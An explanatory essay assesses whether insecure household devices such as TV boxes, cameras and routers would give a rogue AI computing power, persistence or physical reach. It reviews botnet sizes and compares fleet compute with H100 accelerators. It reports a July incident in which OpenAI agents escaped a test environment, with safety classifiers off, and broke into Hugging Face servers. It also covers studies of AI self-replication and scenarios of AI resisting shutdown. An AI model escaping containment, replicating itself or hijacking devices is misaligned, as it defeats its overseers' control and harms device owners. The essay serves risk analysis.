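# Would insecure household devices give a rogue AI more computing power, staying power or physical reach?

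## The claim that a rogue AI could use household devices, and how to test it

Household devices, also called consumer internet-of-things (IoT) devices, are home products other than PCs and phones that connect to the internet, such as TV boxes, cameras, routers and ovens. Each contains a small computer, and many have weak security. For at least a decade, criminals have taken control of large numbers of them to flood websites with traffic or to rent them out to other criminals. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any human operator. In the autumn of 2026, people in AI and computer security began to argue about whether a rogue AI might also capture household devices and use them to run, spread or resist shutdown.

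The argument started with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. One of his two reasons was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned (as far from what its developers intended) might be able to seize the whole internet with a "persistent botnet", perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of infected machines that an operator controls without the owners' knowledge. The essay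 came out on 12 September, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), so Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from about March to September 2027.

Much of the coverage dropped Amodei's qualification. He wrote about what a swarm could become able to do, and did not predict that one will do it. His sentence also names no kind of machine, and a botnet that fit his description would presumably include office computers and servers as well as cameras. Household devices became the focus a month later, when two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from copying themselves across smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. These small models would spread slowly, whereas Amodei had highly capable swarms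 in mind, so an objection that refutes one warning may not apply to the other.

### What an AI model needs in order to run and spread

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that uses them. Training produces the weights, and inference is running the model to get output. Inference requires enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing speed to do a great deal of arithmetic for every word of output. The most capable models need many accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Small models need far less hardware but are also far less capable.

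It matters a good deal who holds a model's weights, because that determines whether the developer can cut off access. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send in requests over the internet, so the company can watch the traffic and block a user. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, and the developer can't shut down copies that are already out. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported for Axios that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said malicious users had in a number of cases moved to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

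A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It can recruit the machines that a botnet's operator then commands, and neither worms nor botnets need AI. Mirai, malicious software that spread among household devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 of them on its first day, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language explainer *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). A worm that included an AI model would be much larger, because every new machine would need the model's weights and the means to use them.

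The working definition of an AI that spreads by itself comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper calls this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that, without human help, it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy has failed and try another. The researchers tested four agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks that they thought were easier than replicating and adapting in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers judged them far from capable of replicating in the wild, but warned that the tests could not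 rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer out of that definition, because they wanted to bound the risk even if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. This suits the household-device question well, because an open-weight model doesn't need to escape, and the only difficulty is finding machines and keeping access to them.

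Others have since defined autonomous replication differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Anthropic's version puts more weight on exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving when nobody intervenes. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, copying onto new machines and persisting there for long periods. The models that AISI tested in 2025 did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. In the narrower sense that best fits household devices, autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining machines and running working copies of itself on them without human help. This sense no longer includes making money or self-improvement.

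Much of the disagreement clears up once we distinguish an AI that commands a botnet from one that runs on it. In the first case, the model runs on servers elsewhere and the infected cameras only receive commands, while in the second, the infected machines do the inference. Amodei's sentence fits either reading. The Associated Press story *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) explained his botnet as a network of AI bots linked by malware, which suggests an AI running on the machines, though in ordinary security usage the bots are the infected machines themselves.

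### Why security experts doubted the warning or shared it

The bluntest objection came from Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who wrote that the models of Anthropic and its peers need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist essentially only in data centres. He put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild at zero. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) contrasted this with a remark by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Coxon told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's argument is much stronger where household devices are concerned, but it has two gaps, because a model might copy itself into somebody else's data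 centre and a small model does not need a supercomputer.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made the same point about hardware to the AP. He added that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic with some evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Such evidence already existed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models on one test of the whole process rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months. So his objection now rests on the scarcity of suitable machines, which can be measured and could change as small models improve.

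Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that an AI swarm would be easier to restrain than an ordinary botnet. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices and costs its operator little, but an AI swarm also needs models and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can detect it and cut it off; if it uses an open one, someone still has to pay for the computing. Lee told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His argument seems right for an AI that commands a botnet from rented servers. It would no longer hold if the captured devices could run the model themselves, since their owners would then be paying for the electricity and hardware.

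Ciaran Martin, who used to head the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's statement "not a credible warning" because it left out how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would persist and how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel made much the same criticism more bluntly, comparing the idea to a science-fiction plot whose author doesn't have to explain how it would work. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security firm, thought a takeover of the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. These are fair criticisms of a single sentence in a long essay. They show that Amodei had not made his case, but not that nobody could, and Dhamani's doubt about seizing the whole internet does not apply to the more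 modest possibility of an AI that holds a few million devices.

Other critics focused on the incident itself. Sabin noted that the OpenAI agents had misbehaved during a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, switched off. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the episode negligence. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA who now works for the Merlin Group, said companies can monitor agents and restrict what they may do, though this sacrifices some capability and speed. These are good reasons to blame OpenAI and to expect better containment. They are less relevant to what an escaped agent could do, because an agent following a careless instruction can take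 over a camera as easily as one with its own aims.

Some people did share the worry. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Axios that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough for global effect. Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, said thousands of agents making merely "good enough" decisions at machine speed could do real harm. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of new technologies, described to the AP how an AI might get itself onto a cloud provider's hardware, with nobody left who could or would turn it off. From there it could hack more hardware or find money. These scenarios depend little on household devices. Madduluri's swarm would work by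 compromising software companies, and Aguirre's AI would start out as a paying or unnoticed customer of a data centre.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Amodei's company sells the technology he wants slowed, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the company they govern. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, and argued that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better for a company in the lead. However, Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for its rivals. Guerrero-Saade works for a security vendor and sits on OpenAI's Frontier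 Risk Council. Security vendors generally profit from fear of attacks, which should push them towards alarm, but those Sabin quoted were evenly divided, with Doppel and Ivanti worried and iVerify and Expel dismissive. The Future of Life Institute exists to warn about such risks. Martin and Tait, as former officials, and Misra and Thickstun, as academics, have less obvious commercial interests, though Martin and Tait spent careers in agencies whose methods the warning implies are inadequate. Financial interests are therefore little help in judging the claim. The lack of measurement is a larger weakness on both sides, as neither Sabin nor Ortutay gave figures for how much computing power a botnet holds or how long one lasts.

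### Four kinds of leverage

"Using household devices" could mean gaining any of at least four different advantages, and a fleet (many household devices under one operator's control) could provide a lot of one advantage and almost none of another.

Computing power is the advantage Tait and Thickstun had in mind. A test should establish whether the devices can run inference, for how capable a model, and how fast. It should measure their computing power in accelerators, because those are what an AI would otherwise try to get. Adding up the processors in a million TV boxes gives only an upper limit, since a model too big for one box has to be split across several, which must then exchange data over home internet connections.

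A device's position on the network can be useful almost regardless of its processing speed. Every device uses a home internet address, so traffic that passes through it seems to come from an ordinary household. Businesses called residential proxies sell this effect. Many devices together can also mount a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with so much traffic that real users cannot reach it. Either service can earn money. A cheap camera with hardly any memory may be good enough for these uses, with the AI running somewhere else.

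Some devices also act on the physical world or observe it, by heating, cooling, locking, filming or listening. Ortutay listed attacks on electrical grids, water and transport among the things an AI takeover could mean, but those systems mostly have their own industrial controls. Breaking into a utility and switching people's appliances on and off might both cause a power cut, but only the second counts as leverage from household devices.

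Persistence is the ability to survive attempts at removal. Police and companies usually go after a botnet's command servers, the machines from which its operator sends orders. Zhou and Freeman argue that a self-copying model would be hard to shut down because it has no such central point. But a botnet can outlast the AI that controls it. Infected routers may go on running malicious software for months after the AI has stopped running anywhere, and that software would then be only a nuisance to the routers' owners.

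### When leverage is material

Household devices could give a rogue AI any of these advantages and still make no difference, if it could get the same advantage another way. A sensible test is whether the advantage is material, meaning that it changes what the AI could do, or how easily people could stop it, compared with the AI's other options. Those options include the rented hardware in Aguirre's scenario, hacked servers and stolen accounts.

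How much household devices matter depends on what other computers the AI has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of household devices can run ten copies of a model. For an AI that already has 1,000 copies on servers, the fleet adds only 1%. But if defenders find and close every one of those servers, the AI survives only because of those ten copies, which matters if the model is good enough to do anything useful with its survival. The two halves of the test, ability and ease of stopping, therefore need separate answers, because a fleet can fail one and pass the other.

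A large number of infected devices does not settle either half. On 19 March 2026, according to 字母榜, the US Justice Department announced joint action with German and Canadian authorities against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total, most of them cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some with demands for money. If a rogue AI on rented servers had quietly taken over all four botnets the week before, it would have gained cover for its traffic and the means to knock websites offline. But those services were already for sale, so an AI with some money could have bought them without infecting any devices. And if the hosting company had closed its account, the AI would have stopped running, even with 3 million devices still infected. The botnets would have been material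 only if some of the devices could have kept a useful copy of the model running after the servers shut down, or had given the AI something it could not have bought.

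## How many household devices are infected, and how insecure the rest are

Criminals have controlled networks of several hundred thousand household devices since 2016, and by 2025 the largest had passed a million. These figures are less certain than they look, because researchers can count internet addresses much more easily than devices, and a home connection's address often changes.

### Mirai and the factory password

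Mirai was the first botnet of household devices to become a well-known threat. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its first seven months, mostly by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Infected devices searched for new victims by contacting random addresses, and the researchers could recognise the attempts that reached their block. The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. Within a minute 834 devices were searching for others, within ten minutes Mirai had infected 11,000, and within 20 hours 64,500. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, which was slow for a worm. The Windows worm Blaster had doubled every nine minutes. The researchers thought the devices' weak processors and connections might partly explain Mirai's slower growth.

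In September 2016 the Mirai botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a later version began infecting another group of home routers, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by late February 2017. The peak, often quoted as Mirai's size, was divided among more than one operator. After Mirai's source code became public on 30 September, other criminals built their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 clusters of command servers that shared no infrastructure. Judging by traffic at one large American internet provider, the two biggest clusters were about equal in size. The best-supported figure for a single Mirai operator is therefore the 200,000 to 300,000 devices of September, before the code was released.

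The researchers could identify only about a third of the infected devices, and most of those were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. Mirai spread because owners had never changed the password that came with the device. Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same password, and the published code needed just 62 combinations of username and password to capture hundreds of thousands of devices. The design decisions of a handful of electronics companies therefore largely determined which devices made up the botnet.

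### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the cheap TV box

Aisuru, which emerged in late 2024, infected much the same kinds of device. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, estimated its size at 300,000 devices in October 2025, mostly home routers, cameras and video recorders that had outdated software or were still on their factory settings. *Aisuru botnet*, an analysis by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare of evidence from late September to early November, estimated about 500,000, twice as many as four weeks earlier. At that rate of growth, both estimates could have been right when they were made. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by the end of October, Aisuru's operators were renting out hundreds of thousands of the devices to residential proxy services.

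The bigger change came with Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru for Android devices. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it started in October 2025 from machines that Aisuru already controlled, though Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* dates its activity from early August. Benjamin Brundage, who founded Synthient, a small security firm, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) in early December that the botnet had almost doubled within a week. At the beginning of January, Synthient was highly confident that it had passed two million devices. About two-thirds of them were Android TV boxes, and the rest included digital photo frames and tablets.

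These streaming boxes come from many obscure makers rather than well-known brands. They sell for $40 to $400 on the websites of Amazon, Walmart and other large retailers, often with a promise of free access to subscription channels. Many arrive with malicious software installed. Others require the buyer to install an unofficial app store to get the promised channels, and the malicious software comes with that store. Synthient bought several of the models that appeared most often in Kimwolf and found them already running software that sold the owner's connection to a proxy service. The boxes also share a few basic circuit boards with no discernible security, so a criminal who can control one brand can probably control many.

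Owners could protect a camera against Mirai by changing its password, but owners of these TV boxes have no comparable remedy. Synthient advises wiping or destroying infected boxes. Few people will do so, because most have no practical way to find out that their box is infected. Poor security, steady sales and owners who don't notice infections seem enough to explain why TV boxes overtook cameras as the main source of devices for the largest botnets.

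The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), a press release on the March action against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad, reports more than three million infected devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. The release gives video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers as examples, which is probably why press accounts say the four botnets consisted mostly of those. But if Kimwolf still had two million devices in March, and two-thirds of them were TV boxes, then there were about 1.3 million infected boxes, probably the largest single group. This affects how much computing the botnets could do, since a box that plays high-definition video generally has a better processor and more memory than a camera.

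Kimwolf was not the only such botnet. *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing and colleagues, 2025) estimated that another had infected 1.6 million Android televisions in February 2025. In June 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported on Popa, a botnet that had used millions of TV boxes over four years. BadBox 2.0 is the collective name for a vast number of box models that ship with proxy software installed. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it involves many individuals and companies, so its devices are not one operator's fleet.

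### Why the counts disagree

Good-faith counts of the same botnet can differ widely, as those of Kimwolf do. At the start of December 2025, the Chinese security firm XLab took control of one of the internet domains that infected devices contacted for instructions, which let it record the address of every device that contacted that domain. Several of the figures below come from XLab's resulting report, *Kimwolf Exposed*, and all of them describe the botnet between late November 2025 and early January 2026.

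| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Addresses seen in a typical week | Synthient |
| 3.66 million | All addresses that contacted XLab's domain | XLab |
| 2.7 million | Different addresses over three days, 3–5 December | XLab |
| Over 2 million | Infected devices (estimate) | Synthient |
| 1.83 million | Addresses active on the busiest day, 4 December | XLab |
| 450,000 | Addresses that took part in one attack on 23 November | XLab |
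| About 200,000 | Addresses active per day after the operators changed servers | XLab |

The largest counts of infected devices are inflated because internet providers keep giving homes new addresses. On 3, 4 and 5 December, XLab recorded about 1.36 million, 1.83 million and 1.5 million addresses. Only 2.7 million of these 4.69 million were distinct, so the average address appeared on fewer than two of the three days. Some of the missing devices were presumably off, but others had come back under a new address, so the three-day total includes them twice.

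The error grows the longer a count runs. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues saw attempts by Mirai from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices infected at its peak. They warned that this total was a poor measure of the botnet's size, and instead counted the devices active at the start of each hour. An address has little time to change within an hour, but this method misses any device that is off when the count is taken.

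Counting addresses can also make a botnet look too small. The devices in a home usually share one public address, so an infected TV box and an infected photo frame there count as one. XLab had other reasons to treat 1.83 million as a minimum. It controlled only some of the domains that Kimwolf used, and people in different time zones switch their boxes off at different hours. The count reached that figure only because somebody else had knocked out other Kimwolf servers that day, which sent more devices to XLab's domain.

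The two firms' maps also suggest that each saw only part of the botnet. Synthient named Vietnam among the countries with the most infections, but Vietnam is not in XLab's top 15, which Brazil, India and the United States lead. Both firms estimated the total at around two million from partial data obtained by different methods. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is not strong confirmation because Synthient had XLab's published figure when it wrote its report.

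The 200,000 at the bottom of the table counts only the Kimwolf devices that XLab could still see. After losing their servers, the operators had directed the devices to new ones, where XLab could no longer see them. Most of the devices were still infected, so the drop from 1.83 million to 200,000 doesn't mean that defenders had cleaned nearly 90% of them within days.

The Justice Department's figure of three million is probably yet another quantity, the number of devices ever infected. The press release does not explain the method, but its wording, "infected devices hijacked worldwide", reads like a running total. Such a total includes devices since thrown away or taken over by a rival, and it may count a device twice if two botnets infected it. XLab found that Aisuru and Kimwolf had spread together on the same batch of devices in the autumn of 2025, and KrebsOnSecurity described the botnets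 that came after Kimwolf as competing for the same pool of devices.

The right count depends on what the operator wants from the fleet. To run software, the operator needs devices that are switched on at the same time, and their number is close to the daily figure or below it. The figure of 12 million addresses a week is a fair measure if the operator wants to hide traffic behind ordinary homes, because a device that changes its address provides a new one to hide behind.

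### How insecure the other devices are

A fleet's potential size depends on the devices that nobody has captured yet. The broadest survey of devices in ordinary homes, *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019), is now old. It used December 2018 data from Avast, an antivirus company whose software lets customers check their home network for insecure devices. The sample covered 83 million devices, including computers and phones, in 15.5 million homes. It contained only checks that customers had started by hand and whose results they had agreed to share. The software tried about 200 common logins and looked for about 50 known flaws.

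Nearly 47% of the homes contained at least one device with a known vulnerability, but this includes flaws in PCs, and not every flaw lets a stranger take control. Only about 7% of household devices still offered the remote-login service that Mirai had relied on, and about 2% of those accepted a weak password, though the share was 11% among cameras. Among routers from the most popular brand worldwide, fewer than 17% in North America had a guessable administration password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Because these routers all came from the same manufacturer, the regional differences cannot be due only to the brands people buy.

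The sample was large but not random. Kumar and colleagues noted that people who install antivirus software may be more or less careful than average, and that Avast's warnings had probably prompted some of them to fix the problems it found. All the data came from homes with a Windows computer. The mix of products has also changed since then. Roku and Amazon were the leading makers of televisions and streaming devices in North American homes at the time, and the survey has no separate figures for the no-name boxes that later made up much of the Kimwolf botnet.

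Kumar and colleagues also found that on 1 January 2019, 1,865 of about 500,700 homes (0.37%) were probing the internet for vulnerable machines, a sign of infection. That is a minimum, because the count would miss an infected device that only relays other people's traffic. Weaknesses were still more than a hundred times as common as visible infections.

More recent data come mostly from attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reported figures from the security company Zscaler, which blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving internet-connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras drew over 93% of the attacks aimed at a specific kind of device. The ten-year-old Mirai malware accounted for 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs, and some attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old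 router flaw.

Zscaler's findings are consistent with the idea that TV boxes are now the main source of large fleets, because Zscaler counted attempted attacks on its customers' networks, including attempts with no chance of success. Manufacturing and technology companies received most of the attacks, and a campaign against one chemical manufacturer accounted for much of the traffic aimed at Germany, the most targeted country. The data show that criminals still consider routers and cameras worth trying, but provide little evidence about what share of home routers and cameras is vulnerable, and almost none about TV boxes in living rooms.

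The most useful measurement for the boxes comes from Synthient, which in late 2025 examined the exposed devices whose connections were for rent through IPIDEA, then the world's largest residential proxy network. Of the Android devices, 67% had no protection against a stranger taking control, and Synthient found about 6 million vulnerable addresses. The sample gives a rough idea of how many easy targets there were, but it is a bad guide to Android devices in general because many of the devices in it came with proxy software already installed. Kimwolf drew around two million devices largely from this pool, so there were probably at least that many easy targets. There were probably fewer than six million, because one device can appear under several addresses over time. If so, a single botnet had already taken a third or more of the easiest targets, which would explain why its successors had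 to compete for them. Further growth would then depend on sales of new boxes or on finding ways to capture better-protected products.

### What the home router still blocks

Most insecure devices have escaped infection because strangers cannot reach them. A home router normally refuses connections that start from outside, so a camera with a terrible password may be safe as long as nobody on the internet can try to log in to it. In Kumar and colleagues' sample of 15.5 million homes, only about 3% were visible from outside, and a little over half of those had a known vulnerability or a weak password. So roughly 1.5% of homes, or about 230,000, were both reachable and weak. By comparison, 7.2 million homes had a known vulnerability somewhere inside. For every home that a stranger could have attacked directly, about 30 had weaknesses behind a router that kept strangers out.

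Kimwolf weakened this protection. A router is good at stopping outsiders, but it does little about a device inside the home that an outsider is already using. Outsiders use many cheap TV boxes this way from the day they are plugged in. They also use some phones, through apps that the phones' owners installed without knowing what they had agreed to. KrebsOnSecurity gave the example of a guest whose phone joins the Wi-Fi for a few days, after which the host's TV box and photo frame are infected. Chad Seaman, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, told the site that it is out of date to think a home network is safe. The U.S. Justice Department accused both Kimwolf and JackSkid of infecting devices that are traditionally "firewalled" from the internet.

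Defenders have made some progress. Synthient warned 11 proxy companies in December 2025, and IPIDEA blocked its customers' access to home networks before the end of the month. KrebsOnSecurity reported in March that the publicity had slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets had since copied its way of spreading. Police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The boxes are still as insecure as they were before the arrest, so another operator could exploit them.

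The router's protection now depends on what else is in the house. It still blocks the random probing that built Mirai, and a home with no compromised phone or TV box is probably about as well protected as it was in 2018. In a home that has one, attackers can potentially reach every weak device on the network. The number of such homes is uncertain. IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million addresses in a single week, but this was a sales claim, and it counted addresses, not devices. Kimwolf's devices each showed about six addresses in a week. If IPIDEA's changed address as often, 100 million addresses would mean about 17 million devices. These would be in a small minority of the world's homes, though there would be about eight times as many as Kimwolf held.

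### How many devices one operator has held

The Justice Department's total overstates how many devices a single operator controlled, because it covers four botnets and probably includes devices their operators had lost control of. Aisuru and Kimwolf may have had the same owners. XLab attributed both to one group with high confidence because they shared a signing certificate and servers, but KrebsOnSecurity wrote in January that a different group appeared to run Aisuru. Even if one group ran both, Aisuru would add at most about half a million devices to Kimwolf's two million, and fewer after counting devices infected with both only once.

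The evidence therefore supports a range of about 200,000 to 2 million devices held by one operator at once, with the original Mirai at the lower end and Kimwolf at the upper. Aisuru, at 300,000 to 500,000, and Vo1d, at 1.6 million, fall in between. The worst case supported by past botnets is 2 million, and a figure of 3 million would need better evidence that one group controlled all the devices at the same time. Not all 2 million would be running at once. XLab saw 1.36 million addresses on the quietest of its three days in December, and an hourly count like the one for Mirai would have been lower.

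## How much computing power an infected fleet holds

Kimwolf, with about two million devices, is the largest fleet for which there is good evidence. If they had all been ordinary TV boxes running at full speed, they could have done about as much arithmetic as 50 H100 accelerators. They could have read data from memory about as fast as 5,000 H100s. The two figures differ so much because of the way a language model uses a computer.

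### Four limits on running a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer reads the model's parameters from memory (all of them in most small models, only some in many large ones) and does one multiplication and one addition with each. Four properties of the hardware limit how well it can do this. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can do per second. Memory size determines how large a model fits, and a billion parameters take up 1 GB at one byte per parameter. Memory speed is how quickly the processor can read the parameters. The link to other machines matters when a model is too large for one machine.

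Memory speed is often the tightest of these limits. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one step takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but reading the parameters takes about 27 milliseconds, so the chips are idle nearly all the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used to compare chips mainly by arithmetic speed. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for the group that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

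The table below compares household devices with an H100. The H100's arithmetic speed comes from Epoch AI, its memory figures from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the rough speed of its links from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second.

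The other values for household devices are assumptions based on common cheap designs, not measurements of infected devices. For example, a processor with four 1.5-gigahertz cores, each completing eight operations per cycle, can do 48 billion operations a second.

| | Operations per second | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or router | 1 billion | 0.1 GB | 1 GB/s | 7.5 MB/s |
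| TV box | 50 billion | 2 GB | 8.5 GB/s | 7.5 MB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | about 1,000,000 MB/s |
| TV boxes needed to match one H100 | 40,000 | 40 | 400 | 130,000 |

A TV box is far weaker than an H100 in every respect, but the gap is much smaller for memory than for arithmetic or links. Forty boxes have as much memory as an H100, but it takes 40,000 to match its arithmetic speed.

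Most cameras and routers are too small to add useful computing power. *The Big Ones Scare Me* describes language models that the company Pleias has deployed on Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. Most of these models have fewer than 500 million parameters, and all have fewer than two billion. At one byte per parameter, a model with 500 million would need about five times the memory of the camera in the table. A TV box with 2 GB of memory could hold that model and perhaps one with a billion parameters, though the box's operating system takes up part of the memory.

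### Fifty accelerators or five thousand

To express a fleet in accelerators, multiply the number of devices online by the rate each can sustain, and divide by the rate of one accelerator. For arithmetic, this gives

2,000,000 × 50 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 50 H100s,

and for memory speed,

2,000,000 × 8.5 GB/s ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 5,000 H100s.

The more useful figure depends on how the H100's owner uses it. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and takes up 1 GB. A TV box can read it about eight times a second, so it produces about eight tokens a second, slightly faster than most people read. Two million boxes would produce about 17 million tokens a second. An H100 handling one request at a time would produce 3,350, so matching the fleet would indeed take about 5,000 of them.

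But companies that run accelerators rarely use them this way. They have each chip handle many requests together, so that it reads a parameter once and uses it for all of them. The chip can then get much closer to its arithmetic limit, which for this model is about a million tokens a second. At that limit, 17 H100s would match the whole fleet. At 30% of the limit, the share Epoch AI assumed in estimating how much training a large data centre can do, nearly 60 H100s would be needed.

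So when producing text in bulk, two million TV boxes match a few dozen H100s. The figure of 5,000 applies only if the H100s' owner wastes most of their capacity, and even then each reply from a box would take about 400 times as long as one from an H100.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Not all of Kimwolf's devices were TV boxes, and the devices were never all on at once. The next table shows how much correcting for facts like these changes the estimate of computing power.

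| Fleet | H100s, by arithmetic | H100s, by memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million TV boxes at full speed | 50 | 5,000 |
| The two-thirds of Kimwolf that were TV boxes | 34 | 3,400 |
| Two-thirds of the 1.36 million addresses XLab saw on its quietest day | 23 | 2,300 |
| The same boxes with a quarter of their speed available | 6 | 600 |
| 2 million better boxes, with five times the arithmetic and twice the memory speed | 250 | 10,000 |
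| 6 million ordinary boxes, one for every vulnerable address Synthient found | 150 | 15,000 |
| 300,000 cameras and routers, like Mirai in September 2016 | 0.15 | 90 |

The estimate depends most on how fast the boxes are and how much of that speed an operator could use. It also depends on the number format, because Epoch AI's rate for the H100 is for 8-bit numbers, which AI companies now use widely for inference. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the fleet would match about 100 of them in arithmetic speed. No plausible combination of these assumptions would bring the fleet's arithmetic speed to that of thousands of H100s.

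Except for those that assume a quarter of full speed, the figures in the table are upper limits, because they use the hardware's maximum theoretical speed. An infected box also has to run its operating system, play whatever its owner is watching, and often relay a proxy service's traffic. Many boxes have no fan, so the processor slows down as it gets hot. The quarter is a guess, but the true share could easily be that low or lower, because an operator who used all of a box's speed would disrupt playback and might prompt the owner to unplug it.

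Data-centre accelerators also fall short of their specifications, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. Some of the household devices' shortfall therefore cancels out when the two are compared, but probably not most of it, because a data centre's operator can keep its chips cool and busy and doesn't have to share them with household users.

### Why a fleet is many weak machines

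Even with equal total arithmetic capacity, 50 H100s in a data centre can do things that two million TV boxes cannot. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of nine H100s, so 50 H100s could run five copies. Two million boxes with 1 GB free on each have enough total memory for almost 3,000 copies, but each copy would have to be spread across at least 671 boxes. Each token would involve only some of those boxes, but they could exchange results only through their owners' internet connections.

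Those connections are much slower than the ones in a data centre. A box would need more than two minutes to upload 1 GB, while an H100 could pass it to a neighbouring chip in about a thousandth of a second. Producing a token requires moving much less data than that, but delay is also a problem. Even a tiny message commonly takes 20 milliseconds or more to cross the internet, and a box that needs another's result has to wait for it. If producing one token involved 100 such waits in a row, they would add at least two seconds.

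Household devices also drop out without warning. If each of the 671 boxes has a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all of them do is about 0.1%. Keeping duplicates would reduce the risk of interruption, but it would use more of the fleet and would not shorten the delays.

The fleet is therefore more like two million separate computers, each able to run a small model slowly. That may be enough for work that divides into independent pieces, such as writing a different message to each of a million people, but it is a poor substitute for a capable model on a single long, difficult problem. Running a weak model many times sometimes produces an answer that a single run would miss, but something then has to recognise the right answer, and the model cannot solve some problems however many times it runs.

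Matt Tait's objection about supercomputers therefore holds for frontier models even when a fleet contains millions of devices. The fleet's memory and arithmetic are divided among those devices, which makes them unsuitable for such a model even if the totals look sufficient.

### Why training a frontier model is implausible

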